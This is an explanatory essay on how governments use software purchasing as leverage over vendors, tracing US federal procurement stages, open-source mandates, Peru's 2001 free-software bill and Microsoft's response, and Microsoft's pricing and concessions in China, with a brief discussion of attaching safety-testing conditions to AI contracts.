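# Government purchasing as leverage over software vendors: the open-source cases of China and Peru, and safety conditions for AI suppliers

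## How governments buy software, and where their leverage comes from

Procurement is the process by which a public body buys goods and services, from the call for bids to the running of the contract. Ministries, courts, schools and armies buy much of their software from private companies. Lee (2006) notes in *Government Policy toward Open Source Software* that a government is usually the largest consumer of software in its country, and that firms and citizens who deal with it have a reason to use the same software. The White House budget office (OMB, 2026) calls the US federal government "the world's largest buyer".

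In the early 2000s several governments talked openly of replacing Microsoft's products with free alternatives, and Microsoft offered lower prices and other concessions. The idea of using purchasing as leverage has returned now that governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A government could refuse to buy from developers unless they let outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour, disclose the results and report incidents. This is attractive partly because a buyer can often set such terms without waiting for a legislature. How well it works depends on what the government asks for and at what point in the purchase it asks.

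### One purchase, from the need to the subcontractor

Suppose a US federal benefits agency wants an AI system to sort and summarise claims. The purchase would fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal buying, which is being rewritten. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, by late September 2026 the council that maintains the FAR had opened eight of twelve planned rulemakings, and virtually all agencies had already adopted interim texts. Section numbers and labels differ between versions, but the steps of a purchase come in much the same order.

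The agency first writes down its requirements for accuracy, speed, languages and the protection of claimants' data. Vendors often get a say at this point. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that many federal agencies buy through, and its interim *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15* (2025) provides for draft requests for proposals and requests for information before the formal call goes out. A demand that every serious vendor calls impossible will probably not survive this stage, though one that vendors merely dislike might.

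The agency then issues a request for proposals with eligibility conditions, which are pass/fail requirements a vendor must meet to win, such as a requirement that a government laboratory has tested the model. These conditions are the agency's bluntest tool. Under GSA's text, a vendor may clear up ambiguities and minor mistakes in its bid, but cannot use those clarifications to fix a deficiency or a material omission. The agency also takes a risk, because it gets no bids if no vendor meets a condition and has no competition if only one does.

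Bids that pass go on to scoring. Agencies use evaluation factors to give bids credit for things they don't require, which could include a published safety report. The older codified rule, *Subpart 15.3* of the FAR, gives officials "broad discretion" over the factors and their weights, but they must tailor the factors to the purchase and always evaluate price. The rewritten rule keeps the price requirement because it is set by statute.

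How much a safety factor matters then depends on the selection method. In a tradeoff, the agency may pay more for a better bid. Under "lowest price technically acceptable", the cheapest bid that meets the minimum requirements wins, and a vendor gets no credit for testing its model more thoroughly than they demand. An agency that buys this way and cares about testing has to include it in the minimum requirements.

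The contracting officer, the official with authority to commit the government's money, may award the contract at once or draw up a "competitive range" of the bids best suited to further negotiation. GSA's text requires the officer to negotiate with each responsible vendor in that range. Prices and terms can still change at this stage, and a vendor has more reason to improve its offer when it knows it has competitors.

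After the award, the agency works through contract clauses: terms that bind the supplier and carry remedies if it breaks them. Some existing federal clauses already reach past the goods into the supplier's own affairs. GSA's list includes one on audit and records, and another on notifying the government of changes in ownership. The most instructive concerns pricing. On certain negotiated contracts the vendor certifies its cost data, and if the data turn out to be defective, the government can reduce the price. That is an attestation, a vendor's signed statement that it meets a requirement, with money behind it. (Commercial products are generally exempt, so a company selling its ordinary software will rarely meet this clause. The form is what matters here.)

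A contract clause is still useful only if the buyer is willing to enforce it. By the time a supplier breaks one, the agency has trained its staff on the product and moved its files into it, so leaving means paying for retraining, file conversion and new support. These switching costs weaken the agency's position just when it has a complaint.

A government's demands may also fail to reach the company that built the AI model. A systems integrator might win the benefits agency's contract and rent the underlying model from a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available. The agency's clauses bind the integrator, but they bind the developer only through flow-down, the passing of a contract's obligations from the main contractor to its subcontractors. If the duty to report incidents stops at the integrator, the developer doesn't have to report them,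 even though its staff are most likely to know what went wrong.

Current US policy on this is mixed. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum to the heads of agencies, calls for AI that is "effective and trustworthy", but the word "trustworthy" has no effect on a vendor until an official turns it into a condition, an evaluation factor or a contract clause. Wiley's lawyers read the proposed FAR rules as reducing the requirements for buying commercial products and services, which is how agencies buy a great deal of software.

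### Licences and the cost of one more copy

The free alternatives that worried Microsoft were free/libre and open-source software (FLOSS), which anyone may run, study, change and redistribute. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler can turn it into object code, which machines execute. Hahn (2002), in *Government Policy toward Open Source Software*, centres the definition on access to the source code, because it lets users read and adapt a program. The owner of proprietary software restricts copying and change, and usually sells licences to use it. Customers typically receive only the object code, and Lee points out that they therefore depend on the vendor for repairs and upgrades.

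Both kinds of software are expensive to write and cost almost nothing to copy. Suppose a furniture maker sells a desk for $100 and spends $80 building it. Even for a large order, it cannot go much below $80 without losing money on every desk. A software company that sells a licence for $100 could let one important customer have it for $40, or even $5, and still be better off than if it had lost the sale. It could not do this for everyone, because it has to recover the cost of writing the program. This is why, in the economic work that Lee reviews, proprietary developers cannot price at the cost of a copy. But the gap between the price and that cost is wide, and it is wider still where a vendor charges extra to customers who would find it hard to leave.

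A discount is therefore one of the easiest government demands for a software company to grant. FLOSS gives the government a reason to expect one because it is an outside option, meaning something the government can turn to if the deal fails. Lee argues that merely considering FLOSS can strengthen a buyer's negotiating position, especially in a market that one vendor dominates.

Switching to FLOSS saves a government less than a licence fee of zero suggests because, as Lee also stresses, licence fees are only a fraction of what software costs to own. Customising, training, maintenance and support can cancel out the saving, and a government that switches has to duplicate much of what it has already invested in the old system. Lee raises the possibility that a state adopting FLOSS widely could tip the whole market towards it, but in 2006 found no evidence that this had happened anywhere, so a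 vendor facing the threat would have had to guess how likely it was.

### Considering, preferring and mandating

Governments have encouraged FLOSS with policies of varying strength. The mildest require agencies only to *consider* it, as a bill introduced in Oregon's legislature in March 2003 would have done for every new software purchase. Lee does not count this as a pro-FLOSS policy, since an agency could comply and still buy from Microsoft every time. Stronger policies require agencies to *prefer* FLOSS. The Australian Capital Territory's bill of July 2003 originally required public bodies to prefer open-source software "as far as practicable", but was amended to require only that they consider it. The strongest policies *mandate* FLOSS.

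A duty to consider, a preference and a mandate correspond fairly well to the stages of a purchase. A duty to consider adds a step to the official's work but does not change how bids are scored. A preference works like an evaluation factor or a tie-breaker, and a mandate is an eligibility condition.

In practice the categories overlap. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, compiled policies country by country in *Government Open Source Policies*, and several do not fit their labels neatly. The British policy of 2009, which CSIS classes as a preference, told departments to consider both open-source and proprietary software on value for money and to choose open source where the overall cost did not differ significantly. Venezuela's 2004 mandate let agencies apply to a ministry for permission to use other software. A Dutch mandate of 2007 let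 agencies keep proprietary software for a time if they gave reasons.

The CSIS survey is also the best available guide to how common each approach was, at least up to 2010. Its seventh edition, *Government Open Source Policies* (Lewis, 2010), sorts the initiatives of 2000 to 2009 into four groups, one of them for research and development (R&D). It calls a policy "advisory" if it permits FLOSS, which includes requiring that FLOSS be considered.

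| Type of initiative, 2000–2009 | All | Failed | Still under consideration | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 54 | 17 | 21 | 16 | 30% |
| Preference | 115 | 10 | 27 | 78 | 68% |
| Advisory | 93 | 4 | 19 | 70 | 75% |
| R&D | 92 | 2 | 9 | 81 | 88% |
| All types | 354 | 33 | 76 | 245 | 69% |

The introduction to the same edition gives a total of 364, without explaining the difference. Governments approved 88 percent of the R&D initiatives and 30 percent of the mandates. Tech Monitor reported that an early draft of the survey had counted 24 proposals to mandate FLOSS and none in force, so the 16 approvals represent some change. Peru's bills of 2001 and 2002 are among the 17 failures.

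These figures count only the explicit statements of policy that Lewis's team found in press reports, so they leave out governments that simply bought FLOSS because it was cheaper or better. Approving a policy also did not guarantee that computers would run Linux, the best-known FLOSS operating system.

A later count is larger but not comparable. CSIS's *Government's Role in Promoting Open Source Software*, published in 2023 with support from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, covers 669 initiatives between 1999 and 2022, with a peak of 58 in 2003. Mandatory purchasing policies again failed most often, and they seem to have lost popularity after 2013. But according to the notes to the data, CSIS's *Government Open Source Software Policies*, this edition covers only national governments and counts preferences as mandates. The researchers also warn that legislatures leave a public record of their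 failures while ministries mostly do not, which probably makes bills look less successful than decrees.

The later survey also recorded governments' reasons. Modernisation was the most common, while support for national industry accounted for 20 percent and budgets for 18 percent. By their own account, most of these governments were not trying to push a supplier to lower its prices, and any discount that followed may have been a by-product. Taiwan is one of the cases where cost was an open aim. A 2002 initiative there sought to lower licence fees on the government's 1.23 million computers, and CSIS records in a single line that Microsoft cut its prices, without giving the size of the cut.

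A mandate gives a government the most leverage while it is still a bill, or while officials still have a choice, because that is when a vendor has the most to gain from a concession. Once the mandate is binding, no discount can win back the sale, because the law forbids the purchase.

### Price, product and conduct

A buyer with leverage has to decide what to ask for. One option is a lower price, the subject of most early-2000s reports about Microsoft, including those on Taiwan and on Linux purchases in Beijing. A vendor can lower the price for one customer without changing the rest of its business, and the buyer can check the price on the invoice.

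A government can ask for a different product. Belgium decided in 2004 that suppliers must hand over the source code of software that federal bodies commission. Massachusetts adopted a policy of buying software built on open standards, which are publicly available specifications that any vendor can implement, so that the state could switch vendors without much disruption. Meeting such a demand takes engineering work and may weaken the vendor's hold on the customer. The buyer can check compliance by examining the delivered product.

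A government can also ask for different *conduct*, meaning what the supplier does on its own premises, often before the sale and long after it. Examples include testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities before release and telling the government when a model has caused harm. The buyer cannot see any of this in the delivered product, so it has to rely on an attestation or an outside check. The supplier also cannot easily limit the change to one customer, because delaying a release to finish its tests delays it for everybody.

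A government that wants a lower price can threaten to switch to software with no licence fee. To use the same threat to get better safety testing, it needs an alternative that has been tested better. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public so that others can run it themselves, may be cheap to adopt, but publishing the parameters is no evidence that anyone tested it well.

Governments may still be able to buy changes in a vendor's conduct. Testing and reporting may cost a large developer little relative to its revenue, and some developers already do a fair amount of both, so the buyer would mainly be asking them to commit to it by contract. Unlike a discount for one ministry, a change in conduct also protects people who are not party to the contract. But the concessions governments have won from software companies have mostly been on price, and the question is whether the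 same leverage would work for conduct.

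## Peru: the free software bill and Microsoft's response

In December 2001 Edgar Villanueva, a newly elected member of Peru's Congress, introduced Bill 1609, which would have made free and open-source software compulsory throughout the Peruvian state. An agency could have bought proprietary software only where no free program was mature enough for the job. Otherwise a proprietary licence would have disqualified a program, whatever its quality or price. Microsoft, the state's main software supplier, lobbied against the bill, and its chairman, Bill Gates, gave Peru money, software and services while Congress was considering it. In 2005 Congress passed a much milder law. There is no good evidence that Peru ever got a lower price.

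### Where the bill came from

Much of what we know about the bill's origins comes from *Retiring the Network Spokesman* (Chan, 2007), which draws on 13 months of fieldwork in Peru, Argentina and the United States. According to Chan, Villanueva got the idea from Jesús Marquina, a consultant who installed tax software in town halls. Marquina had written the software with pirated Microsoft tools and had to maintain a separate version for each of five municipalities. When he began giving towns the source code, their staff solved problems in ways he had not thought of. In 1996 he explained FLOSS to Villanueva, then mayor of the small Andean town of Andahuaylas. In *Ending Microsoft FUD* (LeBlanc and Tipton, 2002), Villanueva said that as mayor he could not afford the licences he needed.

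The bill's original text was about the state's dependence on software companies and the cost of their licences. As companies released new versions, the state had to keep buying licences, fall behind or copy programs illegally. A government study estimated that 90 percent of the programs in Peruvian agencies were pirated.

The bill became famous for three aims that Villanueva set out a few months later, in his reply to Microsoft: citizens' free access to public information, the permanence of public data, and the security of the state and its citizens. In an earlier article, *Coding Free Software, Coding Free States*, Chan points out that this justification was new. Villanueva had worked on the reply with Proposición, an Argentine-based mailing list of FLOSS activists. One of its founders, Federico Heinz, told Chan that the group first saw free software as a way for governments to spend less,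 and gradually concluded that public bodies must use it even if it costs more. That change matters for claims about prices, because a buyer who would pay more for FLOSS is hard to win back with a discount.

### The two letters

Villanueva had asked Microsoft to put its objections in writing, and Juan Alberto González, the general manager of Microsoft Peru, did so on 21 March 2002. Villanueva answered on 8 April. The Open Source Initiative, an advocacy group, has English translations of both letters on pages titled *The Microsoft FUD letter to Peru* (2009) and *Peru answers MS FUD* (2009). FUD stands for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", and the titles show that the group sided with Villanueva.

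González first complained of discrimination. He wrote that a duty to use FLOSS breached equality before the law and the constitutional freedoms of enterprise and contract, and violated the competition rules in Peru's contracting law. Villanueva replied that the bill set terms for how software was provided but did not restrict who could provide it. Microsoft could offer an office suite on those terms at whatever price it liked. Any buyer sets conditions that some manufacturers won't meet, and a government that refused to buy AI models without outside testing could defend itself in much the same way. In Peru's case the defence was formally right but a little glib. Microsoft would have had to let customers copy and redistribute its programs, which would give away most of what it sells, and Villanueva himself acknowledged that a company could not sell the public sector anything except free software.

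González cited research by the consultancy Gartner that buying software makes up only 8 percent of the total cost of using it, with the rest spent on installation, support, maintenance, administration and downtime. He argued that migration would be expensive and that the bill's supporters had done no cost-benefit analysis. The closest his letter comes to offering a discount is a mention of volume licences, which "can be highly advantageous for the State, as has happened in other countries".

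Villanueva replied that if licences were only 8 percent of the cost, a volume discount could save very little. FLOSS would reduce the other 92 percent, he claimed, because many firms could compete to support it. He also argued that if migration was expensive, it should be done soon, since it would only get harder. He said the Mexican school project that González had cited failed because its backers promoted it on licence savings and then provided almost no money for anything else. These arguments are reasonable in principle, but neither man produced a costing for a single Peruvian agency.

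The exchange on security was more one-sided. González warned of "dangers" without naming any. Villanueva replied, also without evidence, that free software is well known to have fewer bugs. His better argument was that when outsiders can't read the source code, a customer has only the vendor's word that a program is secure, and that licences often forbade users to publish the flaws they found. He also noted that Microsoft's own warranty usually covered only the replacement of a faulty disk.

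González and Villanueva also disagreed about jobs. González said that the Peruvian software industry sold $40 million a year and exported $4 million, and that programmers would lose their main source of income. Villanueva answered that the state was not the industry's main market, and that local technicians who supported foreign proprietary products did low-value work because they could not repair the code. The president of the Peruvian software developers' association told the Associated Press, in *Peruvian lawmaker's effort could ban Microsoft on government computers* (2002), that roughly a quarter of the industry's business came from the government. Villanueva was therefore right about the main market, but some $10 million a year was at stake for an industry that wrote mostly proprietary software.

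González closed by asking why FLOSS needed a law if it was so good. Villanueva answered that the state holds information that citizens must hand over, and that it consists of many semi-independent bodies whose officials would otherwise each decide for themselves.

The exchange made Villanueva something of a celebrity. The Peruvian Linux Users Group posted the bill and both letters online in Spanish and English, and volunteers translated the reply into more than a dozen languages. Chan found that the group's members paid for much of the campaign from their own savings and planned it without talking to Villanueva.

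### The ambassador's letter and the gift

The director of the American Chamber of Commerce of Peru then wrote to the president of Congress, calling the growing number of FLOSS bills discriminatory. In June 2002 the US ambassador, John Hamilton, wrote to him too. Wired News, which obtained a copy of the letter, reported in *PERU* that Hamilton said the United States did not oppose open-source software but preferred a free market. He added that excluding companies like Microsoft would hurt an industry with "the potential to create 15,000" jobs in Peru.

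Accounts differ on how threatening the letter was. Chan calls it threatening and says that Hamilton warned of harm to relations between the two countries. Wired News reported no such warning, though Villanueva told its reporter that he took the letter as "overt pressure". It is also unclear whether Microsoft was behind the letter. Wired News wrote that the company had "apparently" enlisted the ambassador, but Lettice (2002), a journalist at the British technology news site The Register, saw no direct evidence of that in the published excerpts.

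On 15 July 2002 President Alejandro Toledo met Gates and signed an agreement with Microsoft. The next day, *Peru mulls Free Software, Gates gives $550k to Peru Prez* (The Register, 2002) valued the donation at around $550,000 in money, software and consulting, the same total Chan gives. The cash portion is unknown because a Microsoft spokesman would speak only of an undisclosed amount. Chan and IT World Canada's *Gates and Peru President sign IT agreement* both place the signing at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Wired News wrote that Gates flew to Peru and gave the money to the school system, but this seems to be a mistake.

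Under the agreement, Microsoft would help train about 6,000 teachers from some 500 schools, build a government intranet and a public web portal, and set up three centres for training instructors in Microsoft technology. It would also share Windows source code with Peruvian universities for teaching and research. The spokesman said Peru was not expected to give anything in return.

Judging by its timing, the donation looks like a concession to the bill, and the source code for universities looks like an answer to the complaint about secrecy. But Microsoft had recently reached a similar agreement with Mexico, worth about $100 million, and it did not answer when Wired News asked whether the donation was part of a deal. The money donated to Peru was small compared with the $27 million in sales that Microsoft Peru expected that year. The training would also have made a later switch to FLOSS more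 expensive, because thousands of teachers and technicians would have learned Microsoft's products first.

Microsoft had told Villanueva that Peru brought in an insignificant part of its income. He told Wired News that the company was interested in the country anyway because it feared "the cascading effect" if one state passed such a law. If he was right, Microsoft had good reason to spend money on defeating the bill and less reason to cut its prices, because other governments would have asked for the same cut.

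### How the mandate became a duty to compare

Congress kept working on the subject for three more years after the gift and then passed a different law. Two online accounts get this wrong. Free Software Magazine's *Free software and Latin America* describes the bill as "quietly dropped" after the gift, and the Open Source Initiative added a note to its page in September 2005 announcing that Peru had "passed this law".

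The Congreso de la República's *Diario de los Debates* (2005) records the debate of 22 September 2005 on six bills that committees had merged, including Bill 1609. Three of the six date from the legislative years 2002 and 2003, so some legislators evidently kept proposing such bills after the Redmond meeting. Mercedes Cabanillas, who chaired the education committee, told the chamber that the institutions it consulted had agreed that FLOSS should not be compulsory, for economic, legal and employment reasons. González had given essentially the same reasons. The institutions included the American chamber, the business confederation Confiep, the exporters' association and the finance ministry, as well as Peru's free software association. The office of the head of the cabinet had already opposed the mandate in June 2002.

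The finance ministry, however, had recommended that agencies *prefer* FLOSS. In the debate, Javier Diez Canseco, a left-wing congressman, asked that agencies at least choose FLOSS when offers were equal on price and technology. He argued that the state should no more be neutral about software than a health service should be neutral between branded and generic medicines. Congress left the preference out. Villanueva accepted the compromise and predicted that there would be no real neutrality anyway, because free software had so many advantages. The law passed by 61 votes to none.

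Chan studied the campaigners and not the ministries or Microsoft, so her interviews are better on what the advocates thought of this result than on why they lost the mandate. Antonio Ognio of the Linux Users Group regretted that they had got programmers into politics but never organised them. César Cruz, from the same group, thought it worthwhile just to have shown people that Microsoft was not the only option.

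The Congreso de la República's *Ley Nº 28612*, published on 18 October 2005, defines free and proprietary software and favours neither. An agency may not buy hardware that ties it to one type of software if there is any alternative. Before an agency acquires software licences, its computing office must write a report comparing market prices, and costs and benefits over the short, medium and long term. The office must publish the report unless national security prevents it. Heads of agencies who don't comply are liable under administrative, civil and criminal law.

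The regulation that followed in May 2006, the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Aprueban Reglamento de la Ley N° 28612* (2006), requires the report to list the alternative products and compare the costs of licences, hardware, outside support, internal staff and training, using prices no more than two months old. The agency must publish the report before calling for bids. This is more demanding than a duty to consider FLOSS, because the agency has to make its cost comparison public. But it may also count the impact of changing platform as a cost, which favours whatever it already uses.

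### Did Peru pay less?

Showing that the bill lowered prices would require comparing what Peruvian agencies paid for the same Microsoft product, on similar terms, before and after the bill, and that comparison is missing. The Associated Press gives one price from 2002. The administrator of Callao, the port next to Lima, said that licences for 200 copies of Microsoft's latest office suite would cost $120,000, or $600 a copy. The total was about four times the city's annual computer budget. At $600 a copy, the Redmond donation would have paid for roughly 900 copies.

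A ministry's *Informe técnico previo de evaluación de software* (2008), one of the comparison reports that the law requires, notes that in earlier years the ministry had bought Microsoft volume licences from resellers at "precio Gobierno", a government price. This price may have been a concession, but it could just as well have been an ordinary public-sector discount of the kind González was already advertising in March 2002.

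The 2002 press reports and Chan's two articles document lobbying, a donation and a partnership, but none of them mentions a price cut for the Peruvian state. A discount through resellers might have gone unnoticed, but for now the claim that Bill 1609 lowered Microsoft's prices in Peru has no support. By contrast, the CSIS survey does record a price cut in Taiwan.

A discount may never have come up because Villanueva was proposing a rule and had no contract to award, so Microsoft had nobody to bargain with over price. A cheaper Windows would still have failed his condition. He had also told Vernon, in *An Interview with Dr. Edgar Villanueva*, that state bodies whose proprietary software worked well would choose FLOSS only for future needs, so the threat to Microsoft's existing business was a slow one. It made more sense for Microsoft to persuade Congress and the president than to lower its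 prices.

Many agencies were also already using illegal copies of Microsoft's software. The Associated Press reported a government estimate of $18 million for licensing the pirated programs in use. A discount on that bill would have saved Peru a substantial sum, and the state was under pressure to settle it. The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 037-2005-PCM* (2005) gave agencies until the end of 2006 to inventory their software, and the same office's *Decreto Supremo Nº 077-2008-PCM* (2008) cites a duty under the trade agreement with the United States to regulate how government acquires and manages authorised software. Any hidden concession might appear in the contracts through which agencies replaced their pirated copies.

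### What agencies bought afterwards

When Congress voted in 2005, 18.3 percent of public bodies used some free software, according to a government survey that Cabanillas quoted, and about 30 percent expected to move towards it. Villanueva said that close to 80 percent of the state was still running pirated software. He also praised the armed forces for deciding four months earlier to migrate to free and open-source software for reasons of national security.

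Individual purchasing documents give some idea of what happened in the years since, but they are no substitute for a survey and mostly concern office software, where Microsoft is strongest. Some agencies compared free and proprietary software, including a public university, UNAC (2010), which compared Linux, MySQL and Squid with a Microsoft campus agreement. Others bought Microsoft by default. The finance ministry, which had once recommended a preference for FLOSS, issued *Informe Técnico Previo de Evaluación de Software Nº 001-2008-EF* (2008) to buy Windows licences. The Despacho Presidencial's *Informe de estandarización N° 005-2024-DP-SSG-OTI* (2024) justified Microsoft Office as the standard for the president's own office, which held 430 ageing licences for it.

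In some cases the comparison has become a formality. One agency's *Informe técnico previo de evaluación de software* (2022) states that there is no comparison to make for two of its Microsoft products, because each bundles so many functions. The tax agency, SUNAT (2022), estimated that it needed 12,386 subscriptions a year to a single tier of Microsoft 365. In SUNAT's *Informe 000028-2025-1U4200* (2025), officials declined to evaluate any alternative to the suite, citing the cost and trouble of migrating, and omitted the technical comparison.

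## China: Linux purchases, piracy and Microsoft's falling prices

Unlike Villanueva, the city government of Beijing had a contract to award, and on 28 December 2001 it turned Microsoft down in favour of six Chinese companies, including the Linux developer Red Flag. Over the next six years Microsoft let Chinese officials read the Windows source code, invested heavily in the country and cut some of its Chinese prices by half or more. Some of this was probably a response to the threat of Linux, but the cheapest alternative to a licensed copy of Windows in China was a pirated one, and the best-documented low prices went to consumers and students.

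### The order of December 2001

Seven companies bid for the Beijing order, and only Microsoft won nothing. *China Developing Code Locally* (Moore, 2002), a post to a Harvard mailing list, gives the quantities reported by the South China Morning Post. Most of the order went to Kingsoft, a Beijing software firm, for 11,143 word-processing packages and 4,540 copies of its antivirus program. Red Flag, a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and CS&S were to supply 2,801 Linux systems between them. Linux was thus a fairly small part of the purchase, and the city ordered about four copies of Kingsoft's proprietary word processor for every copy of Linux.

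Shortly after China joined the World Trade Organization and promised to protect intellectual property better, the city was replacing pirated programs in more than 60 departments and agencies, IT World Canada reported. The largest contract, Kingsoft's, was worth 15 million yuan ($1.8 million). Gartner took the result as a sign that China was determined to support its own software vendors, according to an excerpt in Linux Today's *Chinese Firms Could Benefit From Microsoft’s Loss in China*.

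Other public buyers made similar choices. Guangdong's provincial government ordered 4,000 licences for Kingsoft's office suite, according to the South China Morning Post's *Mainland firms favoured for state contracts*. By August 2003 fifteen ministries had chosen the suite's newest version, according to IT World Canada, citing the official People's Daily. Shanghai went furthest, replacing Microsoft's programs on students' computers with Chinese ones after the company demanded full licence fees for software in the city's schools. Some analysts expected Microsoft to respond by cutting its prices, as it had just done in Thailand, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Microsoft Suffers Chinese Triple Whammy*.

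### Reading the Windows source code

Microsoft's most visible concession in those years was to let governments read the Windows source code. Chinese security officials worried that American software might spy on them, and they could not check Windows without its source code. In January 2003 Microsoft announced its Government Security Program, which gave governments free online access to the code with a smart card and under licence restrictions. China joined on 28 February, according to a Microsoft statement (2003). In September a review laboratory opened in Beijing, where seven Chinese institutes and companies gained access to the code, according to Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003).

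Kirkpatrick writes in *How Microsoft conquered China*, a 2007 Fortune article, that governments could also replace certain parts of Windows with their own software. China could therefore use its own encryption, even in the president's office. These rights were still much more limited than those that FLOSS gives its users.

The link to government buying is fairly strong here. *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (Bekker, 2003) reported a widespread view that Microsoft wanted to slow the spread of open source among security-minded agencies. *Microsoft Launches Government Security Program* (Galli, 2003) made the same connection and pointed to Germany, which had announced a move towards Linux the previous June. But Microsoft offered access to 60 governments, including China, and Russia and NATO signed first, so the programme was not designed specifically for China. Beijing's order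 for 2,801 Linux systems can only have been a small part of what worried the company.

Microsoft also courted Chinese officials in other ways. On 27 February 2003, the day before the source-code agreement, it signed a memorandum with the city government that had rejected its bid 14 months earlier. The memorandum covered investment, outsourcing and training, according to Microsoft (2003). InternetNews reported in *Gates Lets China Peek Through Windows* that the company had promised to invest $750 million in China between 2003 and 2005.

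### Beijing buys Microsoft after all

In the first half of 2004 inspectors found Beijing city departments without proper licences for their software, most of it Microsoft's. To settle the problem in one go, the city chose Microsoft's reseller on 17 November for a contract worth 29.25 million yuan ($3.5 million). *Microsoft's buying deals arouse concern* (Wen, 2004) described the contract as covering unlimited licences for three years. Chinese vendors were furious. Li Wuqiang, an official at the science ministry, wrote in a personal capacity that purchases like this broke the Government Procurement Law, which had been in force since January 2003 and required public bodies to buy domestic products unless none were available. The city cancelled the order ten days after the award, as Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft Order Is Canceled by Beijing*.

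The city then bought the software anyway, as Mure Dickie first reported in the Financial Times in February 2005. *Linux vs. Microsoft* (czy2005, 2005) reproduces his article on a blog. A municipal official told Dickie that the city had bought more from Microsoft than from Chinese vendors. Part of the reason was that a central government deadline to stop using pirated software left too little time to introduce local products. The city's alternatives to Microsoft were weaker than the cancelled order had suggested.

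The cancellation could still have earned Beijing a discount. The city kept negotiating with Microsoft afterwards, according to *Beijing to review deals with Microsoft* (Yu, 2004), but both officials and Microsoft refused to give details of the purchases.

In December 2004, the northern province of Shanxi bought 7,000 sets of operating systems, office suites and antivirus programs from four Chinese vendors for 2 million yuan, as Li (2004) reported in *Microsoft outprogrammed by Chinese*. Microsoft had quoted 990,000 yuan for 1,000 copies of Windows (about $120 each) and 1.2 million yuan for Office, apparently also for 1,000 copies. Sang Guoping, a provincial procurement official, said these quotes were two to three times higher than those for the Chinese products.

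So Microsoft faced competitors for a government customer and still asked three times what it charged for Windows in Thailand. Sang added that the law required preferential treatment for domestic products in any case. If Microsoft expected to lose because it was foreign, it had little reason to cut its price.

At Shanxi's quoted prices, the 29.25 million yuan in Beijing's cancelled contract would have paid for Windows and Office on about 13,400 computers. The contract's three years of unlimited licences would have been a bargain if the city had many more computers than that, but press reports of the deal don't give the number.

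### Making people pay

The central government did more for Microsoft's sales in China than any single tender by requiring Chinese computer makers, in 2006, to install legal operating systems before sale. Directions on Microsoft's *Chinese PC Makers to Ship Legal OSs* (2006) attributed the change to Western pressure and to worries that a 90 percent piracy rate would cripple China's own software industry. Kirkpatrick's *Gates in China*, the second part of the Fortune article, reported that Lenovo, the market leader, had been shipping as few as 10 percent of its PCs with legal software. Gates told Kirkpatrick that the share of all new PCs with legal software had risen from about 20 percent to more than 40 percent in 18 months.

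Lenovo's orders give a rough idea of how much money was involved. The company agreed to buy $1.2 billion of Windows in 2006 and up to $1.3 billion of Microsoft software in 2007, according to *Microsoft to Sell over $1 Billion in Software to Lenovo* (2007). Fortune estimated Microsoft's entire Chinese revenue for 2007 at a little over $700 million, so Lenovo's orders must have included software for computers it sold abroad.

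Government offices also had to use legal software. Beijing's city government finished its part in late 2006 and began paying for programs that its employees had pirated. Most of the employees had never adopted Linux. Microsoft gave the city a discount but would not tell Kirkpatrick how large it was.

By then Windows ran on an estimated 90 percent of China's 120 million PCs. Microsoft's revenue in China averaged no more than $7 per PC in use, compared with $100 to $200 in developed countries. The company sold students a package of Windows and Office for $3.

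The $7 is revenue divided by all the PCs in use, including those with pirated software, so it is not the price customers paid. If only one PC in ten had brought Microsoft any money, an average of $7 would mean $70 for each of those PCs. The figure mostly reflects how few people paid, and it would have been low even if Microsoft had never cut a price.

In August 2007, Microsoft also cut the Chinese retail price of Windows Vista Home Basic from 1,521 yuan to 499 ($66), while the recommended price in the United States was $199. Home Premium fell from 1,802 yuan to 899. ABC News' *Microsoft Cuts Vista Price to $66 in China* reported that the cuts were meant to boost sales in a market where pirated copies were common and buyers had long complained that Microsoft set prices without regard to local incomes.

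### Why prices fell

Gates gave piracy as the main reason Windows could compete with Linux in China. "It's easier for our software to compete with Linux when there's piracy," he told Kirkpatrick, because a buyer could get a pirated copy of Windows for the same price as Linux. In back-street shops Linux often cost more than Windows, since it took more disks. Microsoft at first charged the same prices in China as elsewhere, but by 2001 its executives were concluding that this could not work where counterfeit copies cost a few dollars.

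This explanation fits the consumer prices well. A student with a pirated copy of Windows has no reason to want Linux and will not pay $199 for a licence, but might pay $3. Gates was speaking with hindsight, though, to a reporter Microsoft had invited on his trip, and it was convenient to describe years of unpaid licences as a good long-term strategy. But *Yes, Chinese Piracy Has Lost Microsoft a Lot of Windows Revenue* (Meyer, 2018) reports that Steve Ballmer, his successor as chief executive, said in 2018 that 90 percent of Chinese companies had been using Windows and 1 percent had been paying for it, which cost Microsoft $10 billion or more in profit.

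Low incomes are hard to separate from piracy, because people who can't afford a program are likely to copy it. Even without piracy, a software company would want to charge less in a poorer country. But Chinese incomes were even lower in the 1990s, when Microsoft charged its usual prices, so low incomes don't explain why prices fell when they did. Piracy doesn't fully explain the timing either, since it was rampant throughout. In the early 2000s, however, Microsoft gave up on its old pricing, and the state started making computer makers and its own offices buy licences. Microsoft had more to gain from a lower price once some customers were required to buy licences.

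Microsoft's wish for good relations shows mainly in its spending. It opened a research centre in Beijing in 1998, helped to train teachers, and invited officials to help choose the local companies in which it invested $65 million. Kirkpatrick quotes Tim Chen, who ran its Chinese business, as saying that the government would support a foreign company that matched its development agenda, even one it didn't like. The 2006 rules on licensed software were the kind of support Microsoft needed. The wish for good relations may also have made Microsoft more willing to give discounts to ministries and students, but it doesn't explain the Vista cut well, because that came after a year in which the company's position in China had improved.

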